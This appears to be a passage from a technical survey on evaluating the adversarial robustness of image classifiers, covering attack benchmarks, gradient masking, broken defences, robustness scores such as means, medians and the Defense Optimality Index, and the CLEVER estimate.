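For larger networks, the best available reference is a large collection of attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original code. The tests used five CIFAR-10 models with the full test set, then four ImageNet models with 5,000 images and a smaller selection of attacks. For fixed-radius attacks, the benchmark searches for the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds.

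Each attack can make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. An ordinary step uses two passes, one to compute the scores and one to compute the gradient, so the limit allows about 1,000 steps. A wrapper around the model counts the passes. After the limit, it returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no progress. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example found, because some implementations return their last result instead of their best.

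The smallest distance that any attack in the pool finds for an image is that image's point on the *attack frontier*. Together, these distances give a robustness curve that lies on or below the curve of every single attack. AttackBench scores an attack by how close its curve comes to this one. Let A be the model's accuracy on unaltered images and r the radius at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. Then

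optimality = (A·r − area under the attack's curve) / (A·r − area under the frontier's curve),

with both areas measured from radius 0 to r. The score is 1 if the attack matches the frontier on every image, and 0 if it finds nothing within r.

Suppose the frontier distances for five images are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 3.0, as in the earlier robustness curve example. Then A is 0.8, r is 3.0, and the area under the frontier's curve is 0.92. If an attack matches the frontier except that it finds 0.3 instead of 0.2 and 1.2 instead of 0.9, the area under its curve is 1.0. Its optimality is (2.4 − 1.0) / (2.4 − 0.92), or about 0.95.

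The score depends heavily on the most robust image, because that image sets r. If the largest distance were 6.0 instead of 3.0 for both the attack and the frontier, the optimality would rise to 0.98, even though the attack's errors would not change.

An attack can score 1 without finding the true minimum. If every true distance in the example were half the frontier's, the optimality would still be 0.95, because the formula does not use the true distances. Adding a better attack to the pool can lower the scores of all the others.

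The final ranking averages the optimality over the models for each dataset. These are the leading attacks:

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero (0.984) | FMN (0.853) | σ-zero |
| l1 | PDPGD (0.932) | APGD (0.909) | APGD |
| l2 | DDN (0.929) | APGD (0.929) | DDN |
| l-infinity | Targeted APGD (0.976) | APGD (0.975) | Targeted APGD |

Targeted APGD tries several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. APGD was designed for a fixed radius, but with the added search it is competitive with the best minimum-norm attacks. No attack scores 1 in any norm, so even the leading attacks miss smaller perturbations that others find on some images, which is a good reason to combine several attacks.

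The averages also depend on which models are in the benchmark. In l2, ALMA beat DDN on two of the five CIFAR-10 models, with scores of 0.989 and 0.984, but it scored only 0.625 and 0.376 on two others, which brought its average down to 0.76. DDN scored at least 0.83 on all five models.

An attack's implementation can matter as much as its algorithm. In l1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scores 0.909, but the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library, scores only 0.256. The library's version starts from five random points instead of one and uses up its passes before it can try smaller radii. On ImageNet, the original APGD scores 0.362 in l2, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scores 0.959. One difference is that the original maximizes the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib by default uses a ratio of differences between class scores.

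Cinà and colleagues also found bugs. The original code for Brendel and Bethge's attack crashes if the model classifies any of its starting images correctly. One library's DeepFool fails on certain labels, and another's l0 version of FMN crashes during the projection step. Some versions of C&W and FAB compute two gradients where one would do. A large measured distance can therefore reflect a poor implementation or unsuitable settings instead of a robust model.

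### Gradient masking

DeepFool's scores vary widely between models. In l2, the Foolbox library's version scores 0.67 on an undefended CIFAR-10 model but only 0.009 on one with a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. AdvLib's APGD scores 0.958 on the defended model. DeepFool found an adversarial example for every image there, but the changes were so large that we can learn almost nothing about the model from its distances.

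This is an example of gradient masking, a property of a model that makes its gradients useless for finding its adversarial examples. Masking can greatly increase the distances that attacks find without changing the true minimum distances. It can also affect the attack frontier, since all the attacks in AttackBench's pool use gradients.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. In this method, a second network learns from the output probabilities of a first. During training, both networks divide their scores by a constant called the temperature, for example 100, before turning them into probabilities. After training, the temperature goes back to 1.

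Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 87.89% to 5.11%, and the drop on MNIST was even larger. The average minimum number of input features the attack had to change rose by 790% on the MNIST network and 556% on the CIFAR-10 network. The researchers also found that distillation could reduce the gradients used by attacks by a factor of 10³⁰, which they took as a sign that the network had become smoother and less sensitive to changes in its input.

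The temperature is a simpler explanation. It divides the network's scores by 100 during training, so the network must learn to produce much larger scores to make confident predictions. The scores stay large when the division is removed, which explains the roughly 80-fold growth that Carlini and Wagner measured.

For example, in a two-class model with a margin of 5, the probability of the wrong class is about 0.7%. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to this probability. Multiplying the scores by 80 raises the margin to 400 and lowers the probability to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. That is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computed gradient is zero, even though scaling the scores doesn't change the minimal adversarial distance.

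Carlini and Wagner published the first break of defensive distillation in July 2016, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They modified a standard attack by reducing the scores before computing probabilities and making two other minor changes. On MNIST, the modified attack made the network predict the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

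The stronger C&W attacks followed a month later. For randomly chosen target classes, they had to change an average of 16 pixels on an ordinary MNIST network and 19 on a distilled one. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 13 and 15. Distillation thus raised the measured l0 distance by less than 20%, compared with the several hundred percent originally reported. The two studies used different networks and attacks, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

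Carlini and Wagner also found that the older attacks had failed for different reasons. DeepFool and the attack by Szegedy and colleagues failed because their gradients were zero. One version of an attack that changes a few pixels at a time avoided this problem by using the raw scores, but it failed because it gave equal weight to score changes that hardly affected the prediction. The one-step gradient attack still failed after Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down, and they could not explain why. The failure of several attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even when they fail for different reasons.

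An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, chose ones that it misclassified with high confidence, and found that these fooled the distilled network too. They recommended testing any new defence this way.

### A survey of broken defences

Defensive distillation was not an isolated case. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their defences held up against attackers with full access to the model, but none offered a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. They sort the causes into three groups:

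- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence includes a step that cannot be differentiated.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, often because the defence runs a network many times in a row.

Athalye and colleagues designed attacks for each group, using approximate gradients, averages over the randomness, or a change of variables. They used the norm and radius specified in each defence's paper. The attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven defences, and to 5% and 9% for two others. The seventh, a defence for MNIST, retained 55% accuracy.

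The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training in some form. The better one, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 0.031. Carlini and colleagues had tested the same method against exact distances and proved that it helps, at least on a tiny network.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks beat attacks that take many steps.
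- Attacks without access to the gradients beat attacks that use them.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger radius does not increase the success rate.

They caution that these signs may not catch every case. For example, DeepFool would have passed the third check on the k-winners-take-all model because it succeeded on every image when the size of the change was unlimited, even though the distances it found were nearly worthless.

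### Measuring masking directly

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tried to replace such yes-or-no checks with numerical measures. One compares the direction of a one-step attack with the direction in which PGD ends up after ten steps, giving 1 if the directions are identical and a value near 0 if they are unrelated. Another compares successive PGD steps to see how often the attack changes direction. Both require much less computation than a strong attack.

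Gomes tested the measures on CIFAR-10 models, including 11 published defences. Two of these, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, already showed signs of masking. At an l-infinity radius of 8/255, Adversarial Interpolation had 73.5% accuracy under PGD but 39.0% under AutoAttack, and Feature Scatter had 67.5% and 39.0%. These two also had the lowest agreement between the one-step and PGD directions, at 0.45 and 0.48, while the other nine ranged from 0.65 to 0.77.

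However, low agreement does not always mean that PGD is missing adversarial examples. An ordinary, undefended network scored only 0.06, although PGD fooled it on every image. Gomes acknowledges that the values vary with the network's architecture and have to be compared with those of a reliably robust model of the same type. The least successful measure compared the gradients at the original image and at the adversarial example found by DeepFool. Gomes suggests that it may have failed because it depends on how well DeepFool works on each network.

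## How are distances combined into a score for a model, and what does the score hide?

An attack gives one distance per test image. To compare models, researchers usually reduce these distances to a single score, such as the mean or the median. These types of score differ most from one another when the model misclassifies some unaltered images or the attack fails on some.

### Means, medians and areas

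An early score was the mean minimal adversarial distance, which *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses for two-class problems. The paper compares this mean with the average distance from a training point to the nearest one in the other class, and calls the classifier not robust if the adversarial distance is far smaller on average.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided each l2 distance by the l2 norm of the image before averaging. This helps to compare datasets whose images have different numbers of pixels, because changing every pixel by the same amount gives a larger l2 distance in a larger image. It also makes the score depend on brightness. If a dark image with norm 10 and a bright image with norm 40 are both at distance 0.5, their relative distances are 5% and 1.25%, so the dark image appears four times as robust.

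DeepFool measures the distance to any change of prediction, so misclassified images do not count as zero in this average. For these images, the distance measures how hard it is to change a wrong answer, which is a poor measure of security. One of the ImageNet networks in the study had an error rate of 42.6%.

Failed attacks are a bigger problem for the mean. If a failure counts as an infinite distance, a single failure makes the mean infinite. Many papers therefore average over successful attacks only, as Rony and colleagues did. Suppose the true distances for two images are 0.5 and 3, and an attack finds the first but fails on the second. The average over successes is 0.5, while the true mean is 1.75. Each distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimal distance, but an average that leaves out failures can fall below the true mean.

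The median avoids this problem because it depends only on the middle of the sorted list. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, count misclassified images as 0 and failed attacks as infinity. If an attack finds distances of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and fails on a fifth image, the median is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the fifth distance were 3 or 300.

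The median stays finite as long as the attack fails on fewer than half of the images, but it can still be too high. If the attack had failed on the image at 0.2 and found a distance of 3 for the fifth image, the median would have risen to 0.9. When failures count as infinity, the measured median is an upper bound on the true median.

*Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the same convention and reports infinite medians for attacks that fail on more than half of the images, such as a one-step l2 attack on an adversarially trained MNIST network. For the same network, taking the smallest distance from six attacks for each image gave a median of 1.5.

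The area under the robustness curve equals the mean distance if misclassified images count as distance zero and the curve continues until it reaches zero. If researchers stop the curve at a maximum radius, each image contributes its distance or that maximum, whichever is smaller. An image whose attack failed then contributes the maximum, so the area is always finite, but it depends on the maximum chosen.

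The curve starts lower for a model that makes more errors on unaltered images, so *Evaluating the Evaluators* warns against using the area under the curve to compare models with different accuracy. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for control systems that learn to predict the effects of their actions, normalises the area by performance without an attack.

Dividing the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size by ordinary accuracy gives the mean distance over correctly classified images. This normalised score can rise when a model makes more mistakes. Suppose five images have distances of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 3.0, where 0 means the image is misclassified. The normalised score is 1.15. If the model also misclassified the image at 0.2, the score would rise to 1.47, while the mean over all five images would fall from 0.92 to 0.88.

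### How the mean favours easy images

The mean can mislead even when no attack is involved. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, studied a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, no change with l2 size below

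σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This radius grows very quickly as p approaches 1. With 100,000 noisy copies and σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the certified radius from 2.3 to 3.0. That adds as much to the average as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on another image.

A classifier that always gives the same answer can therefore have a very high average. Sun and colleagues compare one with a classifier that has p = 0.9 on every input, using two equally common classes and σ = 1. The number of noisy copies matters because p has to be estimated from them:

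| Noisy copies | Average radius, constant answer | Average radius, p = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher average, although it is wrong on half of the inputs.

This has affected published research. Sun and colleagues found ten papers from major conferences that customised their models and claimed the best results so far. Seven of them based that claim only on the average radius, without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues then trained a model to concentrate on easy images, partly by discarding the hard ones, and achieved the highest average radius yet on CIFAR-10.

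These averages use certified lower bounds, but true distances have the same problem. A constant classifier has infinite distance on images of the class it predicts and zero distance on all others. With ten equally common classes, its mean distance is infinite and its median is zero, so the median is far more sensible here.

### Two early uses of the median

Schott and colleagues chose the median distance because it resists outliers and does not require a radius. They ran many attacks on several MNIST classifiers and kept the smallest distance any attack found for each image. Their own classifier, ABS, learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model best explains the image. A second version, Binary ABS, first turns every pixel black or white.

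| Model | Median l-infinity | Accuracy at l-infinity 0.3 | Median l2 | Median l0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.08 | 0% | 1.1 | 9 |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.34 | 88% | 1.4 | 4 |
| ABS | 0.23 | 8% | 2.3 | 22 |
| Binary ABS | 0.44 | 77% | 1.3 | 36 |

In l-infinity, the adversarially trained network has the best accuracy at radius 0.3, but Binary ABS has the larger median adversarial distance. The network was trained for that radius, and its accuracy drops soon beyond it. Schott and colleagues point out that a radius of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS.

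Weak attacks overestimate the minimal distances, and taking the median does not correct this. With DeepFool alone, the adversarially trained network had a median l2 distance of 9.0. An attack that uses only the predicted labels reduced this to 1.4.

*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2018 competition of that name, which also used the median. Teams submitted classifiers for small photographs in 200 classes or attacks on those classifiers. An attack could query a classifier up to 1,000 times per image and saw only its decisions. For each image, the organisers took the smallest l2 distance found by the five best attacks. If an attack failed, they used the distance to a plain grey image instead. A classifier's score was the median of these smallest distances over the images.

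More than 60 teams took part, according to *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the runner-up in one of the attack tracks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the winning classifier and reports that it beat the next best by 11.41%. That figure is for the mean distance, but the rules specified the median, and the size of a lead can differ greatly between the two.

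### Two models with the same median

Suppose two models have the following distances on the same five images:

- Model A: 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55
- Model B: 0.02, 0.05, 0.50, 2, 3

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Area up to radius 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Area up to radius 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Robust accuracy at radius 0.1 | 100% | 60% |
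| Robust accuracy at radius 1 | 0% | 40% |

The medians are equal, but A is much better at radius 0.1 and B is much better at radius 1. The median doesn't reflect how far the other distances lie from it, so it hides the fact that tiny changes fool B on two of the five images.

B's mean distance is more than twice A's, but two images account for 90% of B's total. By area, A ranks higher if the curve stops at 0.5, and B ranks higher if it stops at 1. The choice of endpoint can therefore decide the ranking, just as the choice of radius can.

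A second number helps, and *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes two measures by Bastani and colleagues: the share of inputs that have an adversarial example within a chosen radius, and the average distance for those inputs. At radius 1, the share is 100% for A and 60% for B, and the average distance is 0.50 for A and 0.19 for B. B fails on fewer inputs at this radius, but the changes that make it fail are much smaller on average.

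Another option is to measure the range of radii over which accuracy stays at or above a required level. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) describes a score that divides this range by a maximum plausible radius, which must be the same for every model. If the required accuracy is 75%, the range extends to 0.48 for A but only to 0.05 for B.

In Saralajew and colleagues' results, three MNIST models had the same median l2 distance, 1.5, although two of them classified 99% of unaltered images correctly and the third only 83%. Their median l-infinity distances were 0.12, 0.38 and 0.11.

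A single number cannot always show which of two classifiers is more robust, because the answer can change with the perturbation radius. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two disjoint finite sets of radii, there are two classifiers and a data distribution such that one classifier is more robust at every radius in the first set and the other at every radius in the second. The two robustness curves can therefore cross arbitrarily many times.

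### Adversarial Frontiers

Scionis and colleagues aimed to rank models by the whole robustness curve instead of at a fixed radius. They tested 30 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences on 1,000 images each in the l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity norms.

Their method combines several minimum-norm attacks and limits the total number of queries, meaning forward and backward passes through the model. The pool includes repeated runs from random starting points and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. A greedy procedure builds the combination:

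1. Start with no attacks.
2. For every attack that could be added or run for longer, calculate how much closer this would bring the combined result to the attack frontier, per extra query.
3. Make the change with the largest gain, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The researchers used 17 defences to choose the combinations and kept the other 13 for testing. They saved a combination at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, so a user can start with the smallest budget and continue the same run if necessary.

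They also added their own minimum-norm version of APGD. It starts with a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. It shrinks the radius towards the smallest distance found so far after a success, and expands the radius after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At set checkpoints, the attack halves its step size and restarts from the best adversarial example. One run searches for a minimal distance, without a separate run for each radius.

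Scionis and colleagues compared the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 test defences, both over the whole curve and at the standard radius for each norm and dataset.

| Norm | At least as close to the attack frontier as AutoAttack | Robust accuracy at the standard radius no higher than AutoAttack's | Average reduction in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
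| l2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| l-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The comparison over the whole curve somewhat favours the new method. The frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as the combinations, so the combinations are not penalised when AutoAttack finds a smaller change that every attack in the pool misses. The researchers also had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve from ten radii per model. The comparison at the standard radius avoids both problems, and the new method has a clear advantage there only in l2. On one ImageNet model at an l2 radius of 3, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. In l-infinity, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average.

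AutoAttack can also use fewer queries, because it stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds. Its average on the test defences ranged from 192 to 7,006 queries and was lowest for models with almost no robustness.

AutoAttack's rankings of these defences change considerably with the radius, but some of the changes reflect small differences in accuracy. At an l2 radius of 0.5, five CIFAR-10 models had robust accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a two-point change could move one of them by four places. Other reversals involve much larger differences. At the same radius, a model trained against l-infinity attacks had 70.3% accuracy under the 12,000-query combination and one trained against three norms had 58.9%, but their order reverses at larger radii.

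### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index as a ranking that needs no radius. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. These distances describe an imaginary model that is as robust as the best real model on every image, and its robustness curve is called the defense frontier. The index is

area under the model's curve / area under the defense frontier,

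with both areas measured up to the radius at which the frontier reaches zero. A score of 100% would mean that the model matches the best distance in the pool on every image.

The larger of models A and B's distances on each image are 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 2 and 3, with a mean of 1.286. The index is 0.50 / 1.286, or 39%, for A and 1.114 / 1.286, or 87%, for B. B scores more than twice as high, even though a change of size 0.05 fools it on two of the five images.

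This happens because the index is the mean distance divided by a number that is the same for every model. Each curve reaches zero by the end of the range, so the area under it equals the model's mean distance, with misclassified images counted as zero. The index therefore ranks models in the same order as their mean distances, and a few very robust images can have a large effect.

Adding a model to the pool can therefore change every score but not the order of the existing models. If a third model had distance 6 on every image, A's score would fall to 8% and B's to 19%, but B's would still be more than twice A's.

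The pool of attacks can change the ranking of models, because better attacks reduce some models' distances more than others'. Still, the ranking was the same at all three query budgets in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset. The clearest change was in l0 on CIFAR-10, where one model's score dropped from 60.3% to 57.0% between 4,000 and 8,000 queries and the model moved from third place to fourth. Three other models' scores rose by about three points because the frontier fell faster than their distances.

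All attacks in the pool use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is unreliable for defences that hide their gradients. Such a defence could receive an undeserved high score. It could also raise the frontier and so lower the scores of all the other models.

A model's rank on the index still depends on the choice of norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranks first in l-infinity ranks 13th in l0, 14th in l1 and 16th in l2. Another model ranks first in l1 and 16th in l-infinity.

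The index also cannot show where two curves cross. In l2, the model trained against three norms scores 60.4% and the one trained against l-infinity attacks scores 59.5%, although the second is 11.4 points more accurate at radius 0.5. Scionis and colleagues say that the area does not show whether a model is stronger at small or large radii, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

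Comparing the full curves avoids this difficulty when one lies above the other at every radius, because the model with the higher curve then has at least as high a mean, median and robust accuracy at any radius. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. If a new model's curve at 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve at 12,000, they reject the new model, because further queries can only lower its curve. The result holds only for that set of attacks, since a better attack might lower the established model's curve.

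### When a fixed radius is the better choice

A fixed radius makes sense when it comes from a threat model, a description of what an attacker can do. Suppose a website accepts any edited copy of a stored image in which every pixel value is within 4/255 of the original, and rejects all others. Robust accuracy at an l-infinity radius of 4/255 then measures what the website's owner needs to know, while the mean and median distances also depend on changes that the website would reject.

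If a similar limit of 0.1 applied in the example of models A and B, A would be the right choice because it would classify all five images correctly under any allowed change. B would fail on two, despite its higher mean and Defense Optimality Index. A fixed radius is also easier to check with exact methods.

The customary 8/255 for CIFAR-10 has no such justification. It makes results comparable, but it also gives researchers a reason to train models for that particular value. Risse and colleagues found that the curves for two models, one trained on handwritten digits and one on pictures of clothing, changed slope near the radius used in training. They suggest this may be a sign of overfitting to that radius. Reporting accuracy at somewhat larger radii as well is therefore useful when the limit on an attacker is only an estimate.

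## How does CLEVER estimate a distance without running an attack?

The scores in the previous section are all based on distances that attacks found, so they depend on the strength of the attack as well as the robustness of the model. Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER because they wanted an attack-agnostic score for classifiers, comparable to BLEU for machine-written text or the Inception score for generated images, which do not depend on how a system produces its output. One of their concerns was adversarial training, which can make a model resist one attack but leave it vulnerable to others.

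CLEVER, short for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness", divides the margin by an estimate of the greatest rate at which it can change near the image. This greatest rate is called the local Lipschitz constant. If the margin is 10 and cannot fall by more than 5 per unit of distance anywhere near the image, an attacker has to move at least 2 units to bring it to zero. This lower bound is easy to prove once the constant is known, but the constant is very hard to compute for deep networks, so CLEVER estimates it from gradients at random points.

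### From whole-network bounds to local ones

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) derived a limit on how much a network can amplify a small change to its input. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W can lengthen a change by a factor of at most W's largest singular value, and the ReLU that follows never lengthens it further. Multiplying the limits for all the layers gives a limit for the whole network.

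For the eight main layers of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the limits on how much each layer can magnify a change in its input were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is about 793,000. The difference between two class scores can change at most √2 times as fast as the full list of scores, so with this product as the limit for the whole network, a margin of 10 rules out adversarial examples only within an l2 distance of about 0.000009. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a small limit would rule out nearby adversarial examples, but that a large one does not prove that any exist.

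The product overestimates the constant because it multiplies the layers' maximum amplifications, as if every layer received its input in the direction it amplifies most. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, describes a correction by Virmaux and Scaman. If the most amplified directions of successive layers were random and independent, the product would be too large by a factor of about π for each pair of neighbouring layers. For AlexNet's eight layers, the correction would divide the constant by π⁷, or about 3,000, leaving about 260. This is only a rough estimate, since the layers of a trained network are not independent. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, according to the same review, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory even a good approximation cannot be computed efficiently in general.

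A second problem is that a global constant covers every possible input. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, observed that an ideal classifier's scores would be nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between them. Those sharp changes determine the global constant, which applies even to images far from them. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore used the greatest rate of change within a ball of radius R around the image.

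CLEVER uses the difference between two class scores instead of treating each score separately. If the scores for "cat" and "dog" both rise by 10 per unit in the same direction, the margin between them does not change, but adding their separate rates would give a limit of 20 per unit on its change. The "cross" in CLEVER's name refers to this use of score differences.

Hein and Andriushchenko found a formula that gives an upper limit on the local constant for networks with one hidden layer. They used softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. Suppose a basic softplus unit has weights (3, 4) and a weighted input of 1 at the original image. Within an l2 radius of 0.2, this input can change by at most 0.2 × 5 = 1, so it stays between 0 and 2, and the unit's slope stays between 0.5 and 0.88. The formula uses the least favourable slope in each term of the gradient's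 norm, which gives an upper limit for the whole ball.

In their experiments, the local limits were up to eight times smaller than those from global constants. The amount of computation grows quickly with more layers, because the method has to treat almost every path through the network separately. Weng and colleagues wanted a score for networks of any depth, so they estimated the local constant instead of proving a limit.

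### The lower bound and its proof

Let g be the margin against one rival class, and measure changes in the lp norm. The dual norm is the lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Let L be the largest value of ‖∇g(y)‖_q over all points y within distance R of the image x. Then no change smaller than

min(g(x) / L, R)

can bring the margin to zero. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any change δ smaller than R. Every point on the straight line from x to x + δ lies inside the ball.
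2. The margin's total change is the sum of its small changes along that line: g(x + δ) − g(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇g(x + tδ) · δ dt.
3. By Hölder's inequality, ∇g(x + tδ) · δ is never below −‖∇g(x + tδ)‖_q ‖δ‖_p, and so never below −L‖δ‖_p.
4. It follows that g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖_p. The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖_p is less than g(x) / L.

The cap at R is necessary because L describes only the slopes inside the ball, and the margin could fall much faster just outside it. For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere, so the bound equals the exact distance if R is large enough.

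With several rival classes, the overall bound is the smallest of the bounds for the individual rivals, as in the linear case. Each rival needs its own L because each margin has its own gradient.

The second step of the proof requires a gradient, but a ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Weng and colleagues extended the proof to ReLU networks by splitting the line at the kinks. The line crosses only finitely many kinks, and between them the margin has a well-defined slope of at most L. Adding up the changes in the margin over the pieces gives the same limit as before.

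Sampling can ignore the kinks too. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) proves that for nearly all networks in practical use, the gradients at points without kinks are enough to determine the Lipschitz constant. Software can return a wrong gradient at a kink. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x is zero for every x, but a program that sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0 computes a slope of −1 at x = 0. Such points take up no volume, so a random sample almost never includes one.

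### Why a correct bound can be far too low

The one-dimensional margin from the DeepFool example, g(x) = x² − 1, shows how much the bound depends on R. At x = 3 the margin is 8, the true distance is 2, and the steepest slope within distance R is 2(3 + R).

| R | Steepest slope L | 8 / L | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.14 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

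The bound cannot exceed R, so a small radius keeps it low. A large radius includes steep slopes away from the shortest route to the boundary, which raise L and lower 8 / L. The best choice is R = 1, where 8 / L and R are equal, but the bound is then only half the true distance.

The remaining gap comes from using the steepest slope in the ball instead of the average slope along the route. The average slope between x = 3 and x = 1 is 4, which gives the exact distance, 8 / 4 = 2. At R = 1 the steepest slope is 8, at x = 4, on the side away from the boundary. The proof has to allow for that slope because it doesn't use the direction of the boundary.

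Hein and Andriushchenko take the largest bound over all values of R, whereas CLEVER uses the same R for every image. With the true L, CLEVER's result is still a valid lower bound, but it may be much lower than the largest one.

Hein and Andriushchenko also note that one can leave out the parts of the ball that are not valid pictures, which can only lower L and raise the bound. CLEVER's published algorithm samples from the whole ball, and Weng and colleagues report using R = 5 in all their experiments, including those in l-infinity. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an l-infinity ball of this size lets each pixel vary by ±5, a range ten times as wide as the valid one. Almost every point in the ball is then an invalid picture, so L may reflect slopes that do not occur at any valid input.

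### Extreme value theory

The software that trains a network can also calculate the gradient of a margin at any point, but it is difficult to find the point in the ball where the gradient is largest. An obvious approach is to try many random points and keep the largest value. On small untrained networks, Nazarov and colleagues found that the largest gradient among 50,000 random points closely tracked the exact constant. They improved on uniform sampling by sampling more heavily from the parts of the input space that looked most promising.

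However, a sampled maximum can never exceed the true one. If the samples miss the steepest point, L is too small and the estimated distance is too large, which is dangerous because it overstates the network's security. Multiplying the largest sampled slope by a safety factor does not always help. *On Using Estimates of Lipschitz Constants in Global Optimization* (1990) presents a class of one-dimensional functions for which a search that relies on such a factor misses the optimum, however large the factor is.

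Weng and colleagues instead used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Its central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which resembles the central limit theorem but concerns maxima instead of averages. Take n independent samples from the same distribution and record the largest. Repeat this many times to obtain a distribution of maxima. As n grows, this distribution may settle into a fixed shape after suitable shifting and rescaling. If it does, and the shape is not just a single point, it must belong to one of three families:

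| Family | Probability that the maximum is at most y | Possible values | Example of original samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−exp(−(y − a)/b)) | Any | Normal distribution |
| Fréchet | exp(−((y − a)/b)^(−c)) | Above a | Cauchy distribution |
| Reverse Weibull | exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) | Below a | Uniform distribution |

The numbers a, b and c set the location, scale and shape. In the reverse Weibull family, a is the upper endpoint, which the maximum cannot exceed.

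Suppose someone draws batches of 1,024 random numbers between 0 and 1 without knowing the upper limit. The largest number in a batch is usually about 0.999. The probability that it falls short of 1 by more than t/1,024 is about e^(−t), so the maximum approximately follows a reverse Weibull distribution with a = 1, b = 1/1,024 and c = 1. Fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima of many batches gives an endpoint close to 1, although no sample reaches it. CLEVER does the same with gradient norms and uses the fitted endpoint as its estimate of L.

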